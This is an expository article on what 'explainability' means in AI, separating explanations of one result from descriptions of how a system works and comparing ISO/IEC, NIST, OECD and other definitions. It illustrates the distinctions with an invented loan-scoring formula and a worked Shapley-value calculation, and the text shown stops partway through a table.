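# What "explainability" means in AI: explaining a specific result and describing how a system works

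## The different questions that "explainability" can refer to

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is explainable if people can get an understandable account of it, but writers differ on what that account must cover. Some mean how the system reached a particular result. Others mean how the system works in general, or even how AI as a whole works. Standards, laws and research papers use the term in one or more of these senses.

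Suppose a bank rejects a woman's loan application after a computer program scores it. If she asks for an explanation, the bank could send three quite different letters.

If a bank's AI program turns down a woman's loan application, the bank could send her three kinds of information. A letter could explain which of her details counted for and against her, and how they added up to a score below the bank's limit. This is a *result explanation*, an account of how a system reached one particular output for one particular input, which researchers call "local". A different letter could describe the procedure for all applicants, including the details the program uses, the weight each carries and the score an applicant needs. This is a *system description*, an account of how one particular system works across all its inputs, which researchers call "global". Or the bank could enclose a leaflet on how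 AI credit-scoring programs find patterns in records of past loans and use them to estimate who will repay. This is *general AI information*. It may be accurate, and it would not need to change if the bank replaced its program with a different one.

The bank could honestly print the word "explanation" at the top of all three. Only the result explanation contains anything about the applicant.

A *model* is the part of the program that turns facts into a result. The *system* is the model together with what surrounds it, such as the form that collects the facts and the rule that converts a score into a yes or a no. The facts that go in are the *input*, and the score or decision that comes out is the *output*. Programmers can write a model by hand, rule by rule. In machine learning they instead supply many examples, such as ten years of old loans marked as repaid or not, and a procedure adjusts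 the model until its outputs fit them, which is called *training*. The resulting models can be "too complicated for even expert users to fully understand", according to the Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from Britain's national academy of sciences. A model whose decision process people cannot follow by inspecting it is an *opaque model*, or black box. As the Royal Society notes, people also use "black box" for a model that its owner keeps secret. That is a different problem, because a secret model may be very simple.

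### A small invented example

Suppose the bank's model is a single formula. The formula, the bank and both applicants are invented.

Score = 20 + 0.6 × income (in thousands of euros) − 8 × missed payments + 2 × years at address

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 40, so it refuses both Anna and Ben. Anna earns 40,000 euros, has missed two payments and has lived at her address for three years, so her score is 20 + 24 − 16 + 6 = 34. Ben earns 20,000 euros, has never missed a payment and has lived at his address for two years, so his score is 20 + 12 − 0 + 4 = 36.

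The system description, which consists of the formula and the limit of 40, is the same for Anna and Ben, but their result explanations differ. Anna's missed payments took 16 points off her score, and without them she would have had 50. Ben missed no payments, but his income earned him half as many points as Anna's earned her. Researchers have formalized both kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations state what change in the input would have changed the result, and contribution scores measure how far each input moved the result from some reference result. If the bank wrote to both applicants that it had considered "income, payment history and length of residence", it would give them part of a system description, but neither would learn why their application failed.

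A more technical phrase doesn't always remove the ambiguity. A bank might promise to explain the "algorithmic process" behind its decisions. That could mean the steps the program went through in one case, which for Anna is the sum ending in 34, or the procedure it applies to every case, which is the formula with its blanks still empty. Both readings are natural, so a bank and its customer can each pick the one that suits them.

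The formula is an easy case because it has only three inputs and fits on one line. Anyone with the system description and Anna's details can work out the result explanation by hand, but nobody can do this for an opaque model by inspecting it.

### Transparency and interpretability

*Transparency*, a term often used alongside explainability, means making appropriate information about a system available to those concerned, whether or not it explains any result. The bank would be transparent about its scoring if it published the formula on its website. Anna might read the formula and still lack an explanation because she doesn't know whether a late phone bill counts as a missed payment. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) defines explainability as reasoning that someone applies to transparent insights into a system, using background knowledge and within a specific context.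 On this definition, transparency provides information that someone must still reason about to reach an explanation. The bank could also explain a good deal to Anna with fairly little transparency, by telling her about her 16 lost points and keeping the rest of the formula to itself.

Writers sometimes use *interpretability* as a synonym for explainability and sometimes as a contrast to it. In the Royal Society briefing's list of terms, "interpretable" implies some sense of how the technology works, while "explainable" implies that a wider range of users can understand why or how a conclusion came about. These definitions put interpretability close to describing a system and explainability close to explaining a result. But the briefing's overview of explainable AI methods covers both. It includes publishing the algorithm and using models with an easily understood structure, as well as methods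 that show what would have to change in an individual case. The Royal Society acknowledges that use of these terms is inconsistent.

Many studies never define explainability. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of research on systems that adjust themselves while running, examined 105 studies and found a definition, explicit or implicit, in only 56. The review gives two definitions of its own. One is for explaining a model, including its capabilities and limitations. The other is for explaining behaviour, for which the review uses the term "local explanations".

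### Explainable in what respect, and to whom

The most useful definition for separating these questions comes from software engineering. For *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) collected 229 papers from several disciplines, compared the definitions in them and discussed the results in a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. They concluded that there are several complementary definitions, which differ mainly in what they leave unspecified, so they wrote one with variables for the unspecified parts. Under their definition, a system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, for an addressee A and in a context C, if and only if some explainer E can give A information I that enables A to understand X in C.

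The aspects that Chazette and colleagues found in the literature include the system in general, its reasoning processes, the relation between its inputs and outputs, the internals of its model, its intentions, its behaviour, its decisions, its performance, and its knowledge about the user or the world. A context is a situation involving a person, a task, a system and an environment, and time pressure or high stakes can change it.

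Calling the bank's scoring system "explainable" is incomplete, like calling someone "taller", until we specify the aspect to be explained, the addressee, the context and the explainer. The aspect could be the decision on Anna's application, which a loan officer explains to her in a letter that gives her two weeks to object. If the officer writes down the sum and Anna follows it, the system is explainable in that respect. The aspect could also be the system's performance, meaning how often the people it approves go on to repay. Neither the sum nor the formula contains that information, so the system's performance is not explainable to Anna unless somebody at the bank has checked it and can tell her.

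Whether a system counts as explainable can also depend on who the explanation is for. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) describes a hypothetical medical diagnosis system that shows its findings on a screen to a patient. The patient lacks the medical knowledge to understand them, so a physician explains them. Under the general definition, the system could still count as explainable, because the physician understands it and passes that understanding on. The paper applies a stricter test because it focuses on systems that explain themselves directly to the end user. Under this test, the system passes if its designers meant the explanations for physicians, but if they meant them for patients, it fails until a layperson can understand the screen without help. Similarly, a bank can call its lending system explainable because its staff understand the scores, even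 if no applicant does.

The definition covers both result explanations and system descriptions, since the aspect explained can be a decision or "the system in general". It seems to exclude general information about AI on its own, because X has to be an aspect of *this* system. A leaflet that applies equally well to every lender's program gives Anna little understanding of the one that scored her. One weakness of the definition is that only the word "understand" implies that an explanation must be true. Chazette and colleagues see an advantage in that word because researchers can measure understanding with questionnaires and usability tests. But a tidy, false account of the formula might leave Anna feeling that she understands her refusal, and only a questionnaire that checked her answers against the real formula would reveal that she doesn't.

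### Expert systems and their two kinds of question

These questions already came up in AI in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers built *expert systems*, programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists. One of the best known, MYCIN, advised physicians on infectious diseases. A typical rule was that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain) and round, there is strong evidence, 0.8 on the program's certainty scale, that it is *Neisseria*.

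MYCIN's explanations started as a tool for finding bugs. Edward Shortliffe, one of its developers, had added a command that displayed the rule the program was working on, in the programming language LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that the group realised the same rules in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a 1977 paper they later revised, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe the resulting commands. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to use, with the conditions it had already established and the one still open. Typing HOW and the number of a condition showed the rules or the physician's own earlier answers that had established it.

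After a consultation, the physician could ask MYCIN two kinds of question in ordinary English. When asked how it knew that "ORGANISM-1" was *E. coli*, MYCIN listed the three rules that had raised its certainty to 0.74, along with something the physician had entered earlier. When asked how it decides that an organism might be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, it listed the evidence that its rules for that conclusion generally use, and offered five rules for inspection. The first reply explains a result, and the second describes part of how the system works. The word "explainability" in a policy or a contract does not show which of these is meant. MYCIN could tell the questions apart because anyone asking about a particular consultation had to name the item in it, such as ORGANISM-1. Scott and colleagues expected most questions to be about a particular consultation.

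*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, a 1981 paper by William Swartout, draws the same distinction between what a program does and what it did in a particular run. It describes a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could translate its own code into English, for example that it sets the reduction factor for calcium to 0.75 if the calcium level is above 10 or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously, and to 1 otherwise. It could also translate the record of a single run, for example that it set the factor for myxedema, a thyroid condition, to 0.67 because the user had reported that condition. These two kinds of explanation match the two senses of "algorithmic process" that people argued about decades later in credit scoring.

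By 1990 researchers had a standard list of three types of explanation, which Chandrasekaran (1990), in *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving*, calls trace-based explanation, knowledge justification and strategic explanation. A trace-based explanation matches the data of one case to the conclusion, for example that this patient has a blocked flow of bile because of high bilirubin, jaundice and a suggestive X-ray. Knowledge justification supports an item in the program's knowledge base, such as why high bilirubin points to that condition, without referring to the patient. Strategic explanation covers the order and method of the search, and it tends to mix the particular with the general. In Chandrasekaran's example, the program never considered one disease because it had already ruled out the wider group, and its strategy is to skip special cases once it has ruled out the general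 case. Tong, in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, gives much the same list, and neither list includes a general description of AI. Tong adds that almost all commercial tools for building expert systems had adopted the trace-based type.

Researchers also disagreed about where an explanation should come from. In Chandrasekaran's terms, a program can "introspect" by looking up the record of its own problem solving, or it can "concoct" a case for the answer that doesn't depend on how it reached the answer. He compares a concocted explanation to a mathematical proof, which persuades without retracing how the mathematician found the theorem. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, reports growing support for explanations that a separate process reconstructs afterwards, and thinks human experts do something similar when they remember only part of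 their reasoning. A concocted explanation can be a good *justification*, a set of reasons sufficient to support the decision, but it may not be *faithful*, that is, it may not match what the system did.

Users also asked for something that neither a trace nor the code could supply. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the digitalis program and voice their questions as they went. He did no formal analysis, but the transcripts show people asking how the program calculated a figure, what "stable" meant when it asked about kidney function, and why it was lowering a dose at all. It was lowering the dose because the patient was facing surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could report that it reduced doses and by how much, but it couldn't give the medical reason. The programmer had known the reason, but the code didn't need it to run, just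 as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Swartout's solution was to have a second program write the first one from a stock of medical facts and principles, and record why each step was there.

Anna could also ask why each missed payment should take off 8 points and not 4. The sum shows that she lost 16 points for her missed payments, and the formula shows that everyone loses 8 for each one, but neither answers her question. A specialist usually had a reason for a rule in an expert system, whereas a trained model may use the figure only because it fitted the past loans.

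## What standards and policy documents say explainability is

If Anna's bank promises its customers "explainability", it might look the word up in a published standard before deciding which of its three letters to send her. The definition it found would depend on which document it used.

Standards bodies wrote some of these documents, and governments, international organisations and regulators wrote the others as principles or guidance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards on AI, which companies follow voluntarily or because a contract requires it. A later section covers binding laws. The wording matters in practice because an auditor who checks a product for "explainability" has to know whether to read the technical manual or ask why the program refused a particular applicant. *In Terms of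 Explainability* (2026), which compares existing definitions, cites earlier research on how standards for explainability would let people build quality models for certification and auditing.

### The ISO/IEC vocabulary and the testing documents

Several other documents use the definition in ISO/IEC 22989:2022, the vocabulary standard for AI. It defines explainability as the ability of an AI system "to express important factors influencing the AI system results" so that people can understand them. According to a note, explainability is meant to answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the action taken was the best one. ISO/IEC (2025) reprinted the definition and the note in TS 42119-2, a specification for testing AI systems.

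The note suggests that explainability means explaining a specific result, since it refers to an action that somebody took, which is a single event. The definition itself is looser, because "results" is plural and a factor can be important across thousands of results without mattering much in Anna's. A letter naming income, payment history and length of residence arguably meets the definition for both Anna and Ben, because the definition doesn't require the bank to tell them how much each factor counted, or in which direction. Read strictly, the verb "express" also means the program has to produce the explanation itself, so a loan officer's letter wouldn't count.

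An older document is much clearer about what explainability covers. In TR 29119-11, a technical report for software testers, ISO/IEC (2020) defined explainability as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result". It defined interpretability separately as the "level of understanding how the underlying (AI) technology works". Understanding Anna's sum ending in 34 therefore counts as explainability, and understanding the bank's formula counts as interpretability.

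The leaflet on credit scoring might fall under interpretability too, because "the underlying (AI) technology" in the definition could mean this bank's model or the general type of model. Both entries describe a level, so a system can have more or less of either, but neither specifies whose understanding counts. Presumably it is the tester's. The report's main concern is that testers of AI systems often can't determine what the correct output should be, and a tester who can't has good reason to want to know how the system reached its output. The newer TS 42119-2 has no entry for interpretability, so a tester who works from it gets the broader 22989 definition without the contrast between explainability and interpretability.

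### TS 6254 and its linked definitions

In September 2025 the same two bodies published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledged "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and chose "explainability" as the umbrella term, defining it as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Most of the important words in that phrase have their own definitions, which determine how broadly it applies.

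*Behaviour* is any observable effect of how the system reaches decisions. It can be a particular decision, a preference among the available options, a relationship among several decisions, or a statistical property of all the decisions the system makes, including future ones. Examples are the program's refusal of Anna's application, the fact that Ben scored higher than she did on half her income, and the rejection rate for applicants under 25. Giving the reasons for Anna's refusal explains one result, while accounting for the rejection rate describes how the system treats applicants in general.

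The specification also adopts the researchers' terms *local* and *global*. Its example of a global explanation is a list of the rules or features that determine a model's outputs. A note to the entry for *explanation* states that explanations "can pertain to a decision or to an AI system".

TS 6254 defines explainability more broadly than some uses of the word and more narrowly than others. It excludes transparency and AI literacy, so the leaflet does not count as an explanation under its definition. It also notes that some people call the same concept "interpretability" and use "explainability" differently, but it does not adopt that distinction.

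In one of their examples, a judge needs both kinds of explanation. When deciding whether to use an automated tool that scores defendants for bail, the judge needs to know about the tool. With one defendant in court, the same judge wants to know how reliable that defendant's risk score is.

The word *outcome* has different meanings across these documents. In TS 6254, an outcome is one of the options the system considers, and the option it picks is the *decision*. For Anna, the outcomes were approval and refusal. In most policy documents, the outcome is what the system produced, so "explaining the outcome" in her case means explaining the refusal.

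### Rationale and justification

TS 6254 uses "reasons" to mean both rationales and justifications. A *rationale* is the information, or the analysis of it, on which the system bases its decisions. A rationale for one decision identifies causes that affected the process leading to it. A *justification* is information sufficient to choose that decision from the available options, with no assumption about what actually affected the process. An explanation is either of these in a form that people can understand.

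Suppose a loan officer looks at Anna's file before writing to her and notices that her rent and the new loan payments together would exceed her take-home pay. That is a good reason to refuse the loan, but the formula doesn't use rent. The rationale for the refusal includes the 16 points she lost for missed payments, and the rent is only a justification. If Anna relies on that justification, moves to a cheaper flat and applies again, she loses the 6 points for her three years at the old address, and her score falls from 34 to 28.

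TS 6254 accepts either kind of reason, so the officer's letter about the rent would still count as an explanation, and a system could in principle qualify as explainable through justifications alone. In 1990 Chandrasekaran distinguished looking up the record of a program's reasoning from concocting a case for its answer, and TS 6254 allows both. It states that, for people who want to do something about a decision, an explanation can favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the inner workings. That may be reasonable when a simplified account leads to the right action, but Anna's did not.

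The specification does include a partial safeguard called *behavioural accuracy*, which is how well the results an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. Someone could apply the rent rule to a thousand past applicants and compare the answers with the program's. The answers would often differ for applicants with low rents and many missed payments. But a rule can match the decisions without having played any part in them. If people with high rents also tend to miss payments, the rent rule might pass the test and still misdescribe what the program did.

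A rationale can also apply to no particular decision, in which case it identifies causes that *can* affect the system's behaviour, past or future. The letter naming income, payment history and length of residence therefore counts as an explanation of the system, and the umbrella definition allows the bank to give that explanation.

### A standard about records

A security document from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), reproduces the definition of explainability from ISO/IEC 22989. It uses "explicability" instead, on the grounds that this is better British English, but treats the two terms as interchangeable. It also gives its own definition of explicability, as the property of an action "to be able to be accounted for or understood". It describes this in "very crude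 terms" as being able to show how the system achieved any result, as in a school instruction to show your working.

ETSI's requirements separate explaining a system from explaining its actions. *Static explicability* is documentation that should give a lay person a reasonable understanding of the main data flows and processing steps. It must cover the system's purpose, the sources and roles of its data, and who is liable for each element. ETSI's example is a garden camera that records which animals cross the lawn at night, trained on pictures labelled cat, dog, fox and badger. A reader of the documentation would learn what the camera is for and where the pictures came from, and could test it by walking a dog past. But the mandatory elements do not include how the camera distinguishes a badger from a fox.

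*Run-time explicability* concerns a particular action. As the system runs, it logs evidence about the action's purpose and the data that contributed to it. The log should include the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved. ETSI compares this to non-repudiation, a security term for making sure that a party to an exchange can't later deny taking part.

For Anna, such a log would show which version of the program handled her form, when, and with what data. Anyone who also had the formula could redo the sum. If the model were opaque, the log would show that the system processed her application, but not why it reached its result. ETSI aims for the rationale behind a decision to be clear and describes research methods for explaining individual decisions, but it doesn't require any of these methods, so its detailed requirements are weaker than the phrase "show your working"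 suggests.

### NIST's use of the same two words

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives "explainability" and "interpretability" nearly the reverse of their meanings in TR 29119-11. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, defines explainability in terms of "the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability in terms of what a system's output means given the purpose it was built for.

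NIST says an organisation can manage a lack of explainability by describing how the system functions, in terms suited to the listener's role and skill. It can often address a lack of interpretability by communicating why the system made a particular prediction or recommendation. So NIST's terms make the bank's formula a matter of explainability and the reason for Anna's refusal a matter of interpretability, while TR 29119-11 uses the two terms the other way round.

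NIST's usage draws on psychology. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8367, 2021), David Broniatowski reviewed experiments on how people make sense of information, especially numbers. He concluded that an explanation accurately describes the mechanism that led to an output, often so that someone can improve the algorithm, while an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals, values and preferences. In his sense, the sum 20 + 24 − 16 + 6 = 34 would be an explanation, and an interpretation would be that the bank considers Anna too likely to fall behind because she has done so twice.

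The reversal isn't exact, however, because the sum is about Anna alone. NIST separates mechanism from meaning, while TR 29119-11 separates a given result from the technology. NIST's framework describes explainability as answering "how" a system made a decision and interpretability as answering "why", and either question can be answered about a single case. The conflict still matters. If a bank orders a program "with explainability", a supplier following NIST could deliver a thorough account of how the program works. A tester following TR 29119-11 could then report that the program lacks explainability because nobody can tell how it reached a given score, and both the supplier and the tester would have used an official definition correctly.

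The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, uses "explainability" in both senses on one page of its *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems* (2022). The paper adopts the definition from ISO/IEC 22989, in which explainability answers the question "why". Just below, it offers lawmakers a "helpful conceptual distinction" in which explainability focuses more on the *how* and interpretability more on the *cause* of a decision.

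People who work on explainable language technology seem to agree with TR 29119-11. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model's inner workings, regardless of any specific output. They saw explainability as the broader term. The Royal Society's list of terms is consistent with this usage. Fifteen interviews are weak evidence about a whole field, but they suggest that NIST's definitions would surprise many of the people who have to apply them.

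### Principles from international organisations

Policy documents mostly start with the people a system affects, and they distinguish less clearly between the system and the result. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Principle 1.3 covers "transparency and explainability" together. In one bullet, the OECD asks those who build and run AI to foster a general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations. In another, it asks them to give plain information, where feasible and useful, on the data, factors, processes or logic that led to a prediction, piece of content, recommendation or decision, so that the people affected can understand the output. In a further bullet, it asks for information that lets those people challenge the output.

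A description of the system is enough to satisfy the general bullet, and a leaflet on AI might come close. Satisfying the bullet on outputs takes information about the specific case. The principle doesn't apply the word "explainability" to either, but the OECD's commentary uses it to mean enabling people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it. The commentary suggests giving the main factors in a decision, or explaining why similar-looking circumstances led to a different outcome, which is what Ben might ask if a neighbour on the same income got a loan. So an organisation could quote principle 1.3 to support giving a general description, but it couldn't fairly quote the commentary for that purpose.

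UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, explicitly includes both senses. Its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) first ties explainability to making the outcome of an AI system intelligible, then extends the term to the input, output and functioning of "each algorithmic building block" and to how each block contributes to the outcome. This is easy for the bank's formula, which has three blocks and a starting figure. For a large neural network, it is either impossible or undefined, depending on what counts as a block. TS 6254 is more realistic, noting that a structure of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, isn't usually intelligible to anyone. For decisions with serious or lasting effects, UNESCO asks for a meaningful explanation with the decision, so the affected person has a claim to more than the general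 account.

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, use two words for overlapping ideas. "Explicability" is an ethical principle that requires transparent processes, open communication about a system's capabilities and purpose, and decisions that can be explained, as far as possible, to the people they affect. "Explainability" is part of a requirement for transparency, and covers both a system's technical processes and the related human decisions, such as where to use it. The guidelines say people should be able to demand a suitable explanation of a system's decision-making process when the system significantly affects their lives.

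"Decision-making process" has the same double meaning as the bank's "algorithmic process", so either an explanation of a specific result or a description of how the system works could meet the demand. The expert group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such models it proposed other measures, including traceability, auditability and clear communication about what the system can do. These may be sensible precautions, but they do not explain the result, even though the principle's stated aims include letting people contest decisions.

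The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty's explanatory report treats explainability and interpretability as two aspects of transparency. Explainability is the capacity to give understandable explanations of why a system produces its predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Interpretability is the ability to understand how the system produces them, including its internal workings and logic. These definitions are close to those in TR 29119-11 and very different from NIST's. The report blurs the distinction slightly by suggesting that, in sensitive fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, transparency might take the form of a list of the factors a system considers, since that list could be identical for every patient or defendant.

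### The British division into process and outcome

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, wrote *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022) with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The guidance is meant to help organisations explain AI decisions "to the people affected by them", so its audience is much narrower than that of the ISO/IEC documents.

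The guidance divides explanations into *process-based* and *outcome-based*. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasoning behind a particular result in plain language. If a person made the final decision with help from an AI system, the explanation also covers how and why that person reached the decision.

A process-based explanation should demonstrate that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system. It is not quite a system description, because it covers the organisation's conduct rather than how the system works. The bank could tell Anna that it tested the program for bias before introducing it, that a named manager is responsible, and that it reviews the results every year. This might reassure her that the bank is careful, and it could help a regulator, but without the formula or even a list of its inputs, she would not learn how the program scores anyone.

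The division applies to six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. For data, a process-based explanation might cover how the bank collected and checked the old loan records, while an outcome-based one would cover which of Anna's details went into her score. "Rationale" means the reasons that led to a decision, as in TS 6254. But TS 6254 also accepts a justification, which has no equivalent in the guidance, so the officer's letter about the rent would be a poor rationale explanation under the guidance.

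### How researchers draw the line

Researchers have used clearer terms for the split than most policymakers, although they also disagree about the headings. In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They divided it into global and local interpretability, and gave the rejection of a particular loan application as an example of the local kind.

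*AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) later presented their definition as a definition of explainability, an error that a footnote added after publication corrects. The mistake is easy to make because much of the literature treats the two terms as synonyms. Comparing documents by their headings can therefore mislead, since the same definition may appear under different terms.

Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), separated understanding how a model works, which he called transparency, from explanations that people extract from a model after training. He divided transparency into three kinds. A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through the whole calculation. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* illustrates this with an early-warning system for physics students that weighs two measured factors, knowledge of physics and of how to solve physics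 problems, so a user could trace the effect of both by hand. *Decomposability* means that each part of a model has an understandable meaning, and *algorithmic transparency* concerns the procedure used to train the model.

Algorithmic transparency, the last of these, is closer to general AI information than to a description of the system that refused Anna. A bank might fully understand its training procedure and still not know how the resulting model treats missed payments. The same procedure would produce a different model if it were given another bank's old loans.

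*A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), by Guidotti, Monreale, Ruggieri and colleagues, gives the plainest division, sorting research by the problem it tries to solve. *Model explanation* aims to produce an understandable model that imitates the opaque one as a whole. *Outcome explanation* aims to account for the result for one input, and need not explain the rest of the model's logic. *Model inspection* reveals a particular property of the model, such as how sensitive its predictions are to a change in income. The bank and its supplier could have used these terms in their contract instead of "explainability".

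### Sorting the official definitions

The table sorts the official texts by what they include under explainability, whatever they include under neighbouring words.

| Text | What people should be able to understand | Audience | Stated purpose | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Important factors influencing results | Humans in general | To answer "Why?" | Result, loosely worded |
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | How the system came up with a given result | Unspecified; written for testers | None in the definition | Result |
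| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Reasons for the system's behaviour | A given human audience | Finding causes of errors, checking reasons, strengthening confidence | Both |
| ETSI | Purpose and data of the system; evidence about an action | Lay people; developers and others in the supply chain | Trust, and proof of what took part in an action | Both |
| NIST framework | Mechanisms underlying operation | Operators, overseers and users | Insight into functionality and trustworthiness | Mainly system |
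| OECD principle 1.3 | How a system arrived at an outcome (commentary) | People affected | Understanding and challenging the output | Result in the commentary; both in the principle |
| UNESCO | The outcome, and each building block's part in it | People affected, among others | Intelligible and traceable outcomes | Both |
| EU expert group | Technical processes and related human decisions | People affected, with explanations adapted to their expertise | Contesting decisions, among others | Both |
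| Council of Europe report | Why a system produces its outputs | People affected, among others | Understanding the reasoning in sensitive fields | Result |
| ICO and Turing Institute | The reasoning behind a decision, and the organisation's conduct | People affected | Explaining AI decisions to them | Result, plus governance |

Two of these classifications are debatable. ISO/IEC 22989 is under "result" because of its note, and a reader who ignored the note could fairly move it to "both". NIST is under "mainly system" because of the remedy it recommends, although its "how" question can be about a single decision. General information about AI is not enough on its own to meet any of the definitions of explainability. The OECD's bullet on general understanding comes closest to allowing it, and TS 6254 explicitly excludes AI literacy.

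## How a specific result is explained

Most of the official definitions cover explanations of a specific result but don't specify how to produce one. The three main methods are tracing the model's calculation, giving each input a contribution score, and offering a counterfactual explanation. All three are easy to apply to the bank's formula, which gave Anna 34 points when she needed 40, but even there they give her different answers.

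### Tracing the calculation

To produce a trace, someone repeats the model's steps using Anna's details and writes them down. Anna receives an itemised sum, 20 + 24 − 16 + 6 = 34. MYCIN gave physicians the same kind of account, with rules instead of points.

You can explain a model's result by tracing the steps that produced it, if there are few enough of them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a model with three if-then rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and number of past crimes. To explain a prediction, you find the rule that applied and state it. A trace of a large neural network would be just as faithful, but nobody could use it because it would contain millions of multiplications.

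Even a short trace has a problem, because which item looks like the reason depends on how the bank wrote the formula. The 16 points are the only deduction on Anna's bill, so she would naturally blame the missed payments. Now suppose that every applicant had ten payments due, and the bank rewrites the formula to count the payments made on time:

Score = −60 + 0.6 × income (in thousands of euros) + 8 × payments on time + 2 × years at address

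Every applicant's score is unchanged, but Anna's breakdown is now −60 + 24 + 64 + 6 = 34, and her payment history has become the largest item in her favour. The bank can call an input good or bad for her only by comparing it with something.

### Contribution scores

Because a contribution score measures movement away from a reference result, it needs a reference as well as the model and Anna's details. Suppose the bank's average applicant earns 45,000 euros, has missed 0.5 payments and has lived at the same address for 5 years, which gives a score of 53. Anna is 19 points below that, and each input accounts for part of the gap:

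- Income: 0.6 × (40 − 45) = −3
- Missed payments: −8 × (2 − 0.5) = −12
- Years at address: 2 × (3 − 5) = −4

The three contributions add up to 34 − 53 = −19. They stay the same if the bank counts on-time payments instead of missed ones. Anna would receive a chart or a ranked list with missed payments at the top. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under EU data protection law, includes one such chart. It starts from an average score of 0.7 for "good credit" and shows how an applicant's details lower it to 0.32.

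Simple subtraction works here because each input in the formula adds or removes its own points whatever the others are. In many models a missed payment might cost more at a low income than at a high one. If you then change the average applicant into Anna one input at a time, each input's effect depends on the order. The usual solution comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on his formula:

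φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the contribution of input i, for example missed payments, and n is the number of inputs, here 3.
- S is a set of *other* inputs that already have Anna's values, and |S| is how many there are. The sum (Σ) runs over every possible S, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have Anna's values and the rest have the reference values. The second bracket is therefore the change in score when missed payments switch to Anna's value too.
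- The first bracket is a weight. It is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before input i. (The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1.)

For Anna's missed payments there are four sets to go through:

| Inputs already switched to Anna's values | Weight | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 53 | 41 | −12 |
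| Income | 1/6 | 50 | 38 | −12 |
| Years at address | 1/6 | 49 | 37 | −12 |
| Income and years at address | 1/3 | 46 | 34 | −12 |

The change is always −12, because everything else in the formula cancels out. The weights in the average add up to 1, so the average is also −12. In a linear model, the Shapley formula therefore reduces to the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value.

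The case for using Shapley values rests on a theorem. Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the numbers add up to the actual result, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when a change to the model increases that input's effect.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the largest contributions are the most useful ones to know about. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) give an example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, using a credit score where higher means riskier. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, independently of the other factors.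 The Shapley formula divides the joint 4 points equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a letter that lists the two largest contributions names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons would. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the applicant would not learn from the letter that it was worth checking.

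### How the reference group changes the main reason

The reference can also be something other than the average applicant. Suppose Anna applied through a city branch, where the average applicant earns 60,000 euros, has missed 1.5 payments and has lived at the same address for 4 years. That applicant scores 52, almost the same as the earlier reference.

| Anna compared with | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Total |
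|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (score 53) | −3 | −12 | −4 | −19 |
| City branch applicants (score 52) | −12 | −4 | −2 | −18 |

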